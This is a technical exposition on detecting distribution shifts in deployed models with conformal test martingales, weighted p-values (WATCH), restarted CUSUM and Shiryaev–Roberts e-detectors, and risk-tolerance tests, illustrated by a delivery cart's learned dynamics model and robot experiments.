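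After a long calibration, large errors get conformal p-values below 0.10. Under the new schedule, 25% of p-values fall below 0.10, and a sceptic who bets optimally on them reaches a wealth of 20 after about 32 steps, if successive speeds are independent. She would also need about 32 steps if the schedule had stayed the same but the rates of large errors had risen to 20% at low speed and 45% at high speed, since 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.45 is also 0.25. The engineer therefore cannot tell from her alarm whether the schedule or the error rates at each speed changed.

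P-values from the model's own predictive distribution condition on the current state, so they avoid the ambiguity between changed dynamics and different states if the model correctly predicts larger errors at high speed. Rank-based p-values need another correction.

### Weighting the old transitions

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) weights each calibration transition by the *density ratio* w(x) = g(x)/f(x), where f is the old density of the input x and g is the new one. Transitions whose inputs have become more common therefore count more. In the example, w is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for slow states and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for fast ones.

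To see why this is the right weight, imagine n calibration transitions and one new transition in a shuffled pile. If nothing has changed, each of them is equally likely to be the new one. If fast driving has become more common, a fast transition is more likely to be the new one. Let h(y | x) be the transition law, which is the same before and after. For independent transitions, the likelihood that number i is new and all the others are old is

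g(xᵢ) h(yᵢ | xᵢ) × ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ f(xⱼ) h(yⱼ | xⱼ) = w(xᵢ) × ∏ⱼ f(xⱼ) h(yⱼ | xⱼ).

The product on the right runs over all n + 1 transitions, so it doesn't depend on i. The probability that transition i is the new one is therefore w(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all n + 1 weights. The law h cancels only if it has not changed, and in that case we don't need to know it.

The *weighted conformal p-value* replaces counts by weights:

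p = (weight of scores above the newest + θ × weight of scores equal to it) / (weight of all scores).

Given the scores but not their order, the probability that a particular score is the newest equals its share of the total weight. The random number θ therefore makes p uniform, as it does for ordinary ranks.

With 1,000 calibration transitions, the example looks like this:

| | Transitions | Large errors | Weight of each | Total weight | Weight of large errors |
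|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 800 | 40 | 0.25 | 200 | 10 |
| Fast | 200 | 60 | 4 | 800 | 240 |
| Together | 1,000 | 100 | | 1,000 | 250 |

Large errors made up 10% of the calibration transitions but carry 25% of the weight. Their p-values now lie between 0 and about 0.25 and occur 25% of the time, so the sceptic can no longer profit from the new schedule, but she can still profit from a fault. If a fault raises the rate of large errors at high speed from 30% to 50%, the overall rate becomes 41% instead of the 25% expected from the weights, and the best bet on large errors takes about 49 steps to detect the fault.

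The monitor now raises no alarm, although large errors are two and a half times as common. In WATCH, the same weights also adjust the model's prediction intervals, so a 90% interval still contains the outcome about 90% of the time. But if a controller keeps using the old error bound, errors will exceed it on 25% of transitions instead of 10%, and the controller will get no warning.

### A second martingale for the inputs

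Engineers rarely know the density ratio, so WATCH estimates it with a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. With equal numbers of each in the training data, an ideal classifier gives a fast state an 80% probability of being new, and the odds, 0.8/0.2, equal the weight of 4.

WATCH also runs an ordinary conformal test martingale on the inputs alone, using the distance to the nearest neighbour as the score. Until this martingale reaches a threshold, the main one ranks errors with equal weights. After that, the monitor freezes the calibration set and starts weighting it, and the classifier keeps learning from new inputs. Prinster and colleagues use the two martingales together to diagnose the cause of an alarm:

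| Martingale on inputs | Weighted martingale on errors | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Different inputs, and the weights compensate for them |
| No alarm | Alarm | Changed law |
| Alarm | Alarm | Inputs too different for the weights to compensate |

The diagnosis in the last row is the least certain, because the inputs and the law may both have changed. The weighted martingale tests two premises together, that the law is the same and that the weights are right, and an alarm means that at least one is false. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a fixed-sample test of the same premises and interprets a rejection the same way. Failing to reject confirms neither premise, because a change in the law can leave the distribution of the scores unchanged. This happened with the absolute errors when the track tilted first one way and then the other.

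### Bad weights and unseen states

Suppose the classifier puts the new share of fast driving at 50% when it is really 80%. The weights are then 0.625 and 2.5, and large errors hold 17.5% of the weight but occur 25% of the time. A sceptic who knows this raises an alarm after about 170 steps, although the cart is healthy. Wrong weights can also hide a fault. If the classifier puts the share at 80% when it is really 60%, the rate of large errors at high speed can rise from 30% to about 38% before the overall rate exceeds the expected 25%.

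Prinster and colleagues produced such a failure on synthetic data with a shift that logistic regression could not represent, because it can only separate old from new inputs along a straight boundary. The weighted martingale raised an alarm when the classifier was a logistic regression, but adapted to the same shift and raised no alarm when the classifier was a small neural network. A logistic regression on speed would fail in the same way if a cart that used to drive at medium speed now drove either very slowly or very fast.

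The engineer can check the weights without using prediction errors, by comparing the weighted calibration set with the live stream. In the example with the 50% estimate, the weighted calibration set contains 50% fast transitions and the live stream contains 80%. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) develops sequential procedures to confirm that a weighting achieves a prescribed balance on the incoming data. The engineer must fix the weighting before monitoring starts, so these procedures don't directly cover WATCH's classifier, which keeps learning.

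No weighting helps with states that never occurred during calibration. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states that weighting requires every input that can occur now to have been possible under the calibration distribution. If the cart reaches a speed it has never driven before, a good classifier recognises the new states with near certainty, so the old transitions get almost no weight and the new transition gets nearly all of it. The new transition's p-value is then close to the random number θ, however large the error.

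WATCH therefore sets θ to zero once the new transition's share of the weight reaches the allowed miss rate (for example, 10% for a 90% interval), at which point the weighted prediction interval is infinitely wide. The p-value then drops towards zero and the wealth grows. The false-alarm bound depends on uniform p-values, and this rule deliberately breaks that uniformity, so such an alarm means only that the model is operating where it has no comparable data.

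Freezing the calibration set also weakens the guarantee. All later p-values depend on the same calibration transitions, so they are not independent, and the theorem of Prinster and colleagues covers only the first weighted p-value. Prinster and colleagues suggest either drawing a new calibration set for every test point or assuming the frozen set is large enough to match the true distribution of scores. In the cart example, with exact weights, the weighted share of large errors has a standard error of about 0.026, because only 200 fast transitions carry most of the weight. If the share is off by that much, a sceptic who knows the true value raises a false alarm after about 1,600 steps, or 80 seconds. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) discusses newer martingales that use a fixed reference set but include a penalty for the error in estimating its distribution.

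### What WATCH detected

Prinster and colleagues tested a harmless shift on a medical spending survey with about 33,000 records. A neural network predicted each person's value, and the score was the absolute error. After 500 test records, they more often sampled younger and better-educated people, whose values are easier to predict. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though its 90% intervals now covered more than 90% of outcomes. On average over 200 runs, the weighted martingale raised no alarm, and its intervals narrowed while keeping their coverage.

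To simulate a changed law, they altered the outcomes as a function of the inputs after 100 test records. The table gives the mean delay at a false-alarm level of 1%. The test in the last column uses only whether each weighted prediction interval contains the outcome.

| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Ordinary martingale | Test of the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
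| Bike rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

The first two columns are so similar largely by design, because WATCH uses equal weights until the inputs appear to change. The miss-rate test is slower partly because it ignores the size of the errors, and it also requires setting aside additional data.

Prinster and colleagues varied the severity of the shift on small photographs from CIFAR-10. When brightness was slightly altered and more than half of the images were still clean, the ordinary martingale soon raised an alarm and the weighted one didn't. With the strongest alteration and 30% clean images, the weighted one raised an alarm too. On average across all types of corruption, the weighted martingale raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the ordinary one under mild corruption, and detected the most severe corruption after 130 images instead of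 170. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers mixed some corrupted images into the calibration data to improve the weights.

In tests on the medical data with a mild shift in the inputs, an extreme shift or a changed law, the average wealth in each case matched the table of diagnoses above. An engineer has only one run, though, and averages over 200 runs don't show how often a single run would lead to the wrong diagnosis.

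*What Changed?* (2026) compares a re-implementation of WATCH with a newer monitor that works on blocks of data. On STAGGER, a synthetic benchmark with abrupt changes, WATCH raised an alarm after 34 to 51 samples, much sooner than any block-based method. But WATCH raised an alarm in every run on the forecasting streams, where the data are dependent, so its speed isn't useful on such data.

### Earlier monitors for robots with cameras

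Before WATCH, Luo, Sinha and colleagues at Stanford University (2022) used test martingales on robots. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* replaces p-values with a prediction task. Each run of the robot contributes one image, which the monitor pairs with an old image it has held back. A neural network predicts which of the two is more recent. If nothing has changed, the network has a 50% chance of being right, however well it is trained. After each prediction, the network also trains on the new image.

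The sceptic's wealth is multiplied by 2e/(1 + e) ≈ 1.46 after a correct guess and by 2/(1 + e) ≈ 0.54 after a wrong one. The two factors average 1, so the bet is fair. Her wealth grows in the long run only if the network is right more than 62% of the time, and she needs at least 13 correct guesses to reach the alarm threshold of 100. The published proof shows that each guess, on its own, is right half the time. For her wealth to be a martingale, this must also hold given all the earlier guesses, which it does if the monitor uses each held-back image only once.

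The main test used X-Plane 11, a flight simulator, in which an aircraft steers along the centre of a runway using a camera. The researchers trained the monitor on images from the morning and afternoon, then ran it on evening images in order. Over 100 trials, it raised an alarm after 14.5 images on average, at about 5:12 pm, and never missed the change. The aircraft began to leave the runway consistently at about 6:20 pm. A conformal test martingale with a nearest-neighbour score took 161 images in the trials where it raised an alarm, and missed the change in 34 trials. With features from a pretrained network instead of raw images, it took 37 images and missed the change in one trial.

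An average of 14.5 images is close to the minimum of 13, and the training data probably helped. The network was trained to tell earlier from later images in the same day, so it may already have learned how the light changes. When the researchers slightly misaligned the camera, a change that did not appear in the training images, the alarm took 21.8 images on average. There were two false alarms in 300 trials without any change, which is within the 1% limit.

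They also ran one hardware experiment with a free-flyer, a robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table and steers with gas thrusters. The robot had to dock at a visual target, and after each attempt they stuck another white strip over the target. The monitor raised an alarm at attempt 21, and the robot first failed at attempt 30. Neither conformal martingale raised an alarm before the failure.

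Luo and colleagues monitor inputs because performance may not drop before a failure. Their example is a bolt that works normally as it loosens, then falls out. But the guessing game doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, or new states from new dynamics. In the cart example, a network that always picks the faster transition as the more recent one, and guesses at random when both are alike, is right 80% of the time. This would trigger an alarm after about 26 guesses, even though the transition law hasn't changed.

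Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, tried to identify the fault by running several martingales at once. In the simulator, one martingale used the camera images to detect a degraded sensor. Another used the aircraft's distance and angle from the centre line to detect a new airport. A third used a brightness-sensitive internal feature of an image-recognition network. The first martingale to raise an alarm determines the diagnosis. The table gives the mean number of steps to each alarm.

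| What the researchers changed | Sensor martingale | Environment martingale | Brightness martingale | First alarm correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing noise in the images | 15.5 | 26.2 | none | 100% |
| New airport | 22.7 | 16.4 | none | 100% |
| Darker images | 23.0 | 28.8 | 17.7 | 89% |

The monitors for the sensor and the environment eventually responded to all three changes, so only the order of the alarms distinguished the causes. Ville's inequality bounds each martingale's probability of a false alarm, but not the probability of a wrong diagnosis. Hindy and colleagues also designed each monitor for a fault they then introduced. After an unexpected fault, some monitor might still raise the first alarm and send the engineer to the wrong component.

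Repair worked much better when the fault was diagnosed correctly. Noise in the images raised the squared error of the aircraft's position estimates from 0.17 to 0.89. Replacing the sensor reduced it to 0.18, while retraining the model with equal weight on all the data reduced it only to 0.55. On the free-flyer, the method detected image noise after 23 steps and a new starting position after 18, compared with 32 and 58 for conformal martingales.

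Later methods separate changes in the inputs from changes in the law more directly. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) tests for a concept shift by comparing each input only with inputs that have the same label. WATCH extends the separation to numerical outcomes, which rarely repeat exactly. For the cart, the engineer could group transitions by speed and rank each one only within its group. The p-values then stay uniform without weights, even if the cart drives fast more often. This works if the errors in each group are independent draws from one distribution and the controller doesn't choose its speed in response to earlier errors. The engineer also has to guess the right groups.

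### Nobody has tested these monitors on a learned dynamics model

WATCH's experiments used tabular data and images, in which each record is independent of the one before. The Stanford experiments used moving robots, but their monitors compared images and positions from different runs or starting points. These monitors did not test whether the next state still followed from the current state and action as a model predicted. Luo and colleagues mention system dynamics as a possible input but did not test this.

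A stream of transitions violates the conditions of WATCH's theorem. The first four versions of the paper claimed that weighted p-values are independent for any data distribution if the weights are exact. The fifth corrects this by adding a condition called *bag sufficiency*, which means that each new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues give a counterexample with two tosses of a fair coin and a third result that copies the second toss whenever the first two differ. Each weighted p-value is uniform by itself, but the p-values are dependent, so a sceptic who sees the second can place a bet on the third that returns 1.08 times her stake on average. The cart violates the condition at every step, because its next speed depends on its latest speed and not just on the collection of speeds so far.

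Feedback also undermines the diagnosis. WATCH's tests of a changed law altered only the outcomes, so the inputs stayed the same. On a machine, each outcome becomes part of the next input. If a worn brake lets the cart run faster, both the errors at each speed and the share of fast driving increase. The martingale on the inputs raises an alarm, the weights adjust for the additional fast driving, and the weighted martingale raises an alarm about the remaining errors. WATCH's diagnosis would then be that the inputs are too different, although the brake is the cause.

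The engineer could use one transition from each delivery run, as the Stanford group did with images. Transitions from separate runs are closer to independent, but monitoring becomes much slower. If a run takes two minutes, the 49 steps needed to detect the fault at high speed take more than an hour and a half instead of two and a half seconds.

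## A sudden change after a long quiet period

A monitor can be slow to detect a change even when all its assumptions hold. Suppose the cart's sceptic bets on a shift of half a standard deviation. Her log-wealth falls by an average of 0.125 per step while the cart is healthy and rises by the same average amount after such a shift. If the cart runs for 14 hours before its track tilts and causes this shift, she needs about another 14 hours to recover her starting dollar.

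*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) analyses this delay for bets on conformal p-values and shows how to shorten it.

### How the deficit builds up

The simulations use the power bet with ε = 0.15, which is 0.15p^(−0.85). On a healthy stream, its average log-factor is log 0.15 + 0.85 ≈ −1.05, so 1,000 quiet steps lower log-wealth by about 1,050. The mean of the scores then jumps by 1.2 standard deviations, and log-wealth starts to rise by about 0.28 per step. At that rate, wealth would take about 3,700 steps to reach 20.

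The gains shrink because the shifted scores join the reference set. About 85 steps after the jump, when these scores make up about 8% of the set, the average gain reaches zero. By then the sceptic has regained only about 10 of the 1,050 she had lost, and after that she starts losing again.

Even with a better bet, the delay grows in proportion to the time of the change. In one of their examples, the density of the scores changes from uniform to one proportional to eᵘ, and the sceptic bets with exactly this new density. She still loses 0.041 per quiet step on average, and she can gain at most 0.459 in any step. After n quiet steps, she therefore needs at least 0.041n/0.459 ≈ 0.09n further steps to recover her losses, even if every p-value is as favourable as possible. Her average gain just after the change is only about 0.041 per step, so a realistic delay is at least about as long as the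 quiet period.

### Restarting the bet at every step

The remedy is to start a new bet at every step:

1. Before each step k, a new bettor starts with one dollar and bets on the p-values from step k onwards. Call her wealth after step t M(k, t).
2. Each bettor gets a fixed weight w(k), chosen before monitoring starts.
3. After every step, the monitor either adds up the weighted fortunes w(k)M(k, t) or takes the largest of them, and raises an alarm when the result reaches a threshold.

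The bettor who starts just after the fault has no earlier losses to recover. The weights determine which kind of false-alarm guarantee the monitor has.

If the weights add up to 1, the sceptic splits a single dollar into shares, keeping each share w(k) in cash until step k and betting it from then on. Her total wealth, cash included, is a test martingale that starts at 1. By Ville's inequality, an alarm raised when this wealth reaches 1/α has a false-alarm probability of at most α over the whole deployment. The same bound holds for the largest weighted fortune, because it never exceeds the sum.

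Now suppose every weight is 1, so the sceptic puts in a new dollar at every step. If nothing has changed, her bets are fair, so her expected total at an alarm is at most the expected number of dollars she has put in, which is the expected number of steps. At an alarm with threshold γ she holds at least γ dollars, so the average run length is at least γ. The same argument, applied to a fixed number of steps m, shows that a false alarm within the first m steps has probability at most m/γ.

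### CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts and e-detectors

With unit weights and a single betting function f, the monitor doesn't have to keep track of every bettor. The two statistics follow from their previous values:

sumₜ = (sumₜ₋₁ + 1) × f(pₜ),

maxₜ = max(maxₜ₋₁, 1) × f(pₜ).

The second formula is the CUSUM rule, which Ewan Page published in 1954. The first is the Shiryaev–Roberts rule from the 1960s. In their classical form, both use the likelihood ratio of two known distributions as the payoff. Here are both rules with the bet 0.5/√p, on three unremarkable p-values followed by two small ones:

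| p-value | Payoff | Wealth without restarts | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.01 | 5.00 | 1.24 | 5.00 | 12.0 |
| 0.04 | 2.50 | 3.10 | 12.5 | 32.6 |

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo extended both rules to arbitrary e-processes and called the result an *e-detector*. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) defines an e-detector as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of steps until then. Starting a new e-process at every step and summing their values gives an e-detector, and so does taking the largest value. Both constructions work for the bets against uncertainty sets in the windy grid world and for bets on p-values from the model's own predictions.

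Vovk had already applied CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts to conformal p-values, so the unit-weight restarts are not new for a single bet. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give an example in which these rules are slow. The change comes at step √γ and the delay is also at least of order √γ, whereas a good detector needs only a multiple of log γ. The rules are slow here because the chosen bet cannot exploit the change. The bet's payoff is p + ½, and the change makes p-values near ½ more common but leaves their average at ½. The average payoff after the change is therefore still 1, so the alarm comes about as rarely as a false one, and restarting this bet would not help.

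Another of their examples shows what fresh restarts add when the sceptic divides her money among several bets. Vovk's rules use the ratio of one long-running martingale's current wealth to its wealth at earlier times. This ratio equals the wealth of someone who started at the earlier time only if there is a single bet. When there are several, nearly all the money is in the bets that lost least during the quiet period, usually the ones that stake the least.

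Suppose she splits her money equally among five power bets, with ε = 0.15, 0.3, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The bet with ε = 1 never gains or loses anything. After 1,000 quiet steps, the share with ε = 0.75 has typically shrunk by a factor of e³⁸, and the bolder bets, with smaller ε, have shrunk by far more. If the scores then jump by 1.2 standard deviations, the old rules need about 130 steps to reach a threshold of 10,000, even if the reference set stays clean. A new bettor who starts with equal shares at the jump needs about 18. Simulations by Bhattacharyya and Ramdas with these five bets also show a gap, which grows when the change comes later.

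Restarts take little extra computation if the monitor uses the sum. It can run a separate Shiryaev–Roberts rule for each of the five bets and average the results, so it needs to store only five numbers.

### How long the wait is

The delay depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution from the old one. As with the rows of a transition table, this divergence is the growth rate of the best bet for a sceptic who knows both distributions. For the cart's Gaussian errors, it equals δ²/2.

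Suppose the change comes after T quiet steps. With unit weights, the bettor who starts right after it has to turn one dollar into γ, which takes about log γ/KL steps however long the quiet period was. With weights that add up to 1, her share is only w(T+1), so she has to multiply it by 1/(αw(T+1)). The weights have to shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, but the more slowly they shrink, the shorter the delay. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas choose

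w(k) = 1/log(e + k − 1) − 1/log(e + k).

Each term cancels part of the next, so these weights add up to 1. For large T, log(1/w(T+1)) is about log T + 2 log log T, and the delay is (log T)/KL to first order.

For the cart, with a shift of half a standard deviation and a sceptic who knows its size, the estimates are:

| Situation | Log-wealth to gain | Steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fault at the start, 5% false-alarm probability | 3.0 | 24 |
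| Fault after a million steps, no restarts, 5% | 125,003 | about 1 million |
| Fault after a million steps, weighted restarts, 5% | 22.1 | 177 |
| Unit-weight restarts, one false alarm a day | 14.4 | 115 |

Restarts shorten the delay from 14 hours to nine seconds. Doubling the quiet period adds only about six steps.

No detector can avoid the log T entirely. Divide a deployment of N steps into windows of r steps. The false-alarm probabilities of all the windows together add up to at most α, so at least one window has a false-alarm probability of no more than about αr/N. To detect a change at the start of that window reliably, the detector must respond to r observations that are typical of the new distribution. Such observations are typically about e^(r·KL) times as probable under the new distribution as under the old, so a response to them has a false-alarm probability of at least roughly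 e^(−r·KL). Therefore

r · KL ≥ log(N/(αr)), approximately.

For the cart and a million steps, this gives about 98 steps. The restarted monitor takes 177, because the log log term and the window length still matter at this scale. Their influence vanishes only as N goes to infinity.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove optimality in this limiting sense for one fixed pair of distributions at a time. Their proof covers changes that come late, between some fixed fraction of N and N. For the average run length, they compare only detectors that also keep the probability of a false alarm within m steps below m/γ. Without this condition, a detector could have short delays because it often raised an alarm before the change.

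The proof uses a more elaborate monitor that must learn the best score from the stream. It divides the stream into short blocks, makes a histogram of the ranks in each block, reorders the ranks in the next block so that the recently common ones count as high, and bets that high ranks will be common. The monitor may learn only from earlier ranks, not from the observations themselves. Otherwise it could assign a score of 0 to every value that has already appeared and 1 to every other value, and the newest observation would always rank first, even on a healthy stream.

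In practice, this learning never happens with the published settings, because the number of histogram bins stays at one until the logarithm of the step number reaches 256, which takes more than 10¹¹¹ steps. The version for the average run length also uses one bin unless log γ reaches 256. With a single bin, the monitor has nothing to reorder, so it only bets that high scores will become more common and has no power against a shift in the other direction. An engineer would do better to restart a mixture of bets on both directions.

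### What the simulations measured

The simulations used the fixed bet 0.15p^(−0.85) without any learning. For each time of change, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas generated 50 streams whose mean jumped by 1.2 standard deviations after T steps, and monitored them for another 5T steps at α = 0.05. If no alarm came, they recorded a delay of 5T. (Their printed formula ranks scores in the opposite direction, in which case this bet would lose money on an upward jump. The results only make sense if large scores get small p-values.)

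| Quiet steps T | Alarms without restarts | Alarms with restarts | Median delay with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 28% | no alarm within 1,250 |
| 500 | 0% | 68% | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 86% | 37 |
| 1,500 | 0% | 94% | 38.5 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 100% | 34.5 |

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas report that restarts made detection up to about 350 times faster. The martingale without restarts never raised an alarm in these runs, so its recorded delay is the time limit of 5T, and a longer limit would have given a larger factor.

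The restarted monitor misses many early changes because shifted scores soon make up too much of a small reference set. When a change follows 250 quiet steps, shifted scores make up 8% of the set within about 22 steps of the change, and the bet stops gaining before most runs reach the threshold. A long calibration period before deployment reduces this problem.

Some early changes are undetectable for any monitor that has to learn from the stream what is normal. Saha and Ramdas prove that if the new distribution would also have been acceptable as a normal one, the probability of ever detecting a change after T steps is at most

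(T · KL′ + log 2)/log(1/α),

where KL′ is the divergence of the old distribution from the new one. If the cart's errors shift by half a standard deviation after only ten steps, no such monitor with a 5% false-alarm bound can detect this with a probability above 65%, however long it waits. The later data look exactly like those of a cart that has always behaved this way, so only a monitor with a stated model of the errors can tell that something is wrong.

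On streams without a change, the restarted monitor raised a false alarm within 2,000 steps in 0.1% of 1,000 runs, far below the permitted 5%. This is partly because the simulations used weights proportional to k^(−1.1), which reserve 44% of the sceptic's dollar for restarts after step 2,000.

### Choosing an average run length for a controller

Statisticians often use an average run length of 10,000 in simulations. For a controller that runs at 50 steps a second, this means one false alarm every 200 seconds on average, which is too many if each one stops the machine. Increasing the run length adds surprisingly little delay to detection. The table again assumes a shift of half a standard deviation and the best possible bet.

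| One false alarm every | Average run length in steps | Delay in steps | Delay in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 seconds | 10,000 | 74 | 1.5 |
| hour | 180,000 | 97 | 1.9 |
| day | 4.3 million | 122 | 2.4 |
| week | 30 million | 138 | 2.8 |

Going from 200 seconds to a week reduces the number of false alarms by a factor of about 3,000 and less than doubles the delay.

An average run length describes the wait for the first alarm, but operators usually reset the monitor and carry on. Vovk (2020), in *Conformal e-prediction for change detection*, bounds the long-run frequency of alarms for variants of both rules that restart after each one. With a threshold of c, false alarms occur on at most a fraction 1/c of steps, though this holds only in the limit of long streams. His variants use e-values computed directly from the data instead of p-values. Each e-value has an expected value of 1, but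 not necessarily given the earlier ones, so their running product isn't a martingale. The proof takes the steps in reverse order, which makes the product a martingale. Vovk proves nothing about how quickly his rules detect a change.

### Restarts on dependent transitions

The optimality theory of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas assumes independent observations, and their false-alarm guarantees require exchangeable ones. The e-detectors that raised alarms on every forecasting stream showed that restarting a rank-based bet doesn't remove the need for exchangeability. But restarting itself only requires each new bet to be fair given everything that has happened before, and bets on transitions can meet this condition.

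Saha and Ramdas work this out for a Markov chain with two states. Suppose a wheel either grips or slips at each step. Let p be the probability of a slip after a grip, and q the probability of a slip after another slip. Both are unknown, but each lies within stated limits that exclude 0 and 1. The monitor should raise an alarm if p or q changes.

For every candidate pair (p, q), a new bettor starts at each step. She estimates the probability of a slip from the transitions since her own start as

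(slips after this state + ½)/(visits to this state + 1),

and uses this estimate in the same likelihood-ratio bet as against a single transition table, with the candidate in place of the table. (Saha and Ramdas average each bettor's wealth with 1 so that it never falls below one half.) For each candidate, the monitor adds up the fortunes of all its bettors. It then takes the smallest of these totals over all candidates, and raises an alarm when even that one reaches the threshold.

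This detector is called *non-partitioned* because nobody has to specify in advance which values of p and q are normal and which are faulty. Bettors who start just after the change provide evidence against the old values, but they can't refute the hypothesis that the new values applied from the beginning, since all their data agree with it. Bettors who started long before the change can refute that hypothesis because their data also include the old transitions.

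Both false-alarm guarantees hold for any starting state and don't require independence. Under the average-run-length guarantee, the delay is again log γ divided by a divergence. Here the divergence is between the old and new slip probabilities after each state, averaged over states and weighted by how often the chain visits each one after the change. The proof requires the quiet period to be much longer than log γ, but short enough that log T is much smaller than log γ.

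Suppose slips used to occur independently on 20% of steps, so p = q = 0.2. After a fault, p is 0.1 and q is 0.6. The wheel still slips 20% of the time, but the slips now come in runs. A monitor that only counts slips has nothing to detect. For the Markov detector, the divergence is

0.8 × 0.037 + 0.2 × 0.382 ≈ 0.106,

so with γ = 10,000 the delay is about 87 steps, plus the time needed to learn the new probabilities.

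Saha and Ramdas simulated a detector similar to the Markov detector, but for independent observations with known noise and an unknown mean. They didn't simulate the Markov detector itself. The mean shifted after 500 steps, and the threshold was 1,000. The last column is for an older detector that starts a new confidence interval for the mean at every step. Each average comes from 4,000 runs.

| Shift in standard deviations | log γ/KL | E-detector | Repeated confidence intervals |
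|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 13.8 | 17.3 | 28.5 |
| 1.25 | 8.8 | 11.3 | 16.3 |
| 1.50 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 10.9 |
| 2.00 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 6.3 |

The simple formula is too optimistic by between 25% and 50% here, partly because the detector has to learn both means.

The wheel example has no actions. If a controller starts braking more gently, slips become rarer although the wheel and the floor are the same, and the Markov detector will raise an alarm. To monitor the dynamics alone, the engineer needs separate probabilities for each combination of state and action, and every new bettor has to learn all of them from scratch. This learning slowed the transition-wise monitor in the windy grid world, and restarting the monitor would not speed it up. Bets that use a few shared features, or that are fixed in advance against a known kind of fault, leave much less to relearn after each restart.

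## Slow drift and the choice of reference data

Tyres, bearings and batteries wear out gradually, so there is often no single moment when a machine's dynamics change. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) tested conformal test martingales on gradual changes. Their classifier sorts points into two overlapping groups, A and B, and misclassifies 33% of A points and 6% of B points. In the data it was designed for, a quarter of the points belong to A and the error rate is 13%. The error rate rises as the share of A points grows.

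They raised the share of A points in steps and ran each of three schedules 50 times. The error rates in the table follow from their set-up, and the last column is a rough estimate explained below.

| Drift | Share of A points | Error rate | Log-wealth within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, harmless | 10% to 45%, up 5 points every 75 observations | 9% to 18% | 2.4 |
| Slow, harmful | 50% to 85%, up 5 points every 75 observations | 19% to 29% | 1.5 |
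| Sharp, harmful | 10% to 90%, up 20 points every 150 observations | 9% to 30% | 14 |

The martingales detected only the sharp drift consistently. They had much less power against the two slow drifts and behaved similarly on both, even though the classifier remained acceptable under only one of them.

Both slow drifts raise the error rate by about nine points over 600 observations. The martingale ranks each observation among the earlier ones in the same stream, so it responds to the rise in the error rate rather than its level. In the harmful runs, the error rate was already 19% at the start, but the monitor had no pre-drift data to show that 13% was normal.

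The last column estimates how much there was to win. Suppose a sceptic bets only on whether each prediction is right or wrong, always knows the current error rate, and bets against the average error rate of the stream so far. An alarm at the 5% level requires a log-wealth of log 20 ≈ 3.0. Even this well-informed sceptic typically falls short of that on the slow drifts, whereas the sharp drift offers her several times what she needs. (The real score also ranked the wrong predictions by confidence, so it carried a little more information.)

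After a drift ends, the shifted observations become typical of the stream, as the red wines did, and the wealth starts to fall. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tested the extreme case, in which 75% of the points belonged to A from the first observation. The error rate was twice the original, but the wealth never grew because the stream was exchangeable. When the stream started with 100 observations from the original distribution, a small fraction of the runs raised an alarm.

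### Testing whether a risk has passed a tolerance

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose a test that ignores harmless changes. The engineer chooses a tolerance and a bounded loss, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The null hypothesis is that the *running risk*, the average expected loss over the stream so far, never exceeds the original risk by more than the tolerance.

The test uses a held-out sample of original data to compute an upper bound on the original risk, and the stream to compute a lower bound on the running risk that holds at every step simultaneously. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. A false alarm is possible only if one of the bounds fails, so allowing each a 2.5% chance of failure keeps the probability of a false alarm to at most 5%.

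In the classifier example, the upper bound from 1,000 held-out points is about 2.5 percentage points above the true 13%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the alarm comes when the stream's lower bound passes roughly 20%. Podkopaev and Ramdas raised the share of A points from 25% to 85%, in steps of ten percentage points every 200 observations, and the test consistently detected the harmful rise. They also tested distorted images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to a human eye.

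The guarantee allows the distribution to change at every step but assumes independent observations, whereas a cart's errors depend on its recent states. Henzinger and colleagues' monitor of average prediction scores bounds a similar running average without assuming independence, so an engineer could set a tolerance on that average instead.

The running risk responds slowly because it averages over the whole past. If the error rate rises steadily from the first step, the running risk rises only half as fast. If the error rate stays at 13% for an hour and then jumps to 29%, the running risk takes another 27 minutes to pass 18%, and the lower bound passes it later still. Starting a new test at every step removes this delay, but the guarantee then covers only the average run length, and each test needs a far stricter level than 5%.

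### How far a drift gets before the alarm

The next calculation is an idealised illustration, not an experiment. The cart's standardised errors are independent draws from N(0, 1) until a drift begins. From then on their mean moves by δ at every step, so after t steps it is δt. A sceptic who knows both the drift and the original distribution gains (δt)²/2 in log-wealth at that step. Her total gain is

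δ²(1² + 2² + … + t²)/2 ≈ δ²t³/6,

and it reaches log 20 after about

t = (6 log 20/δ²)^(1/3) steps.

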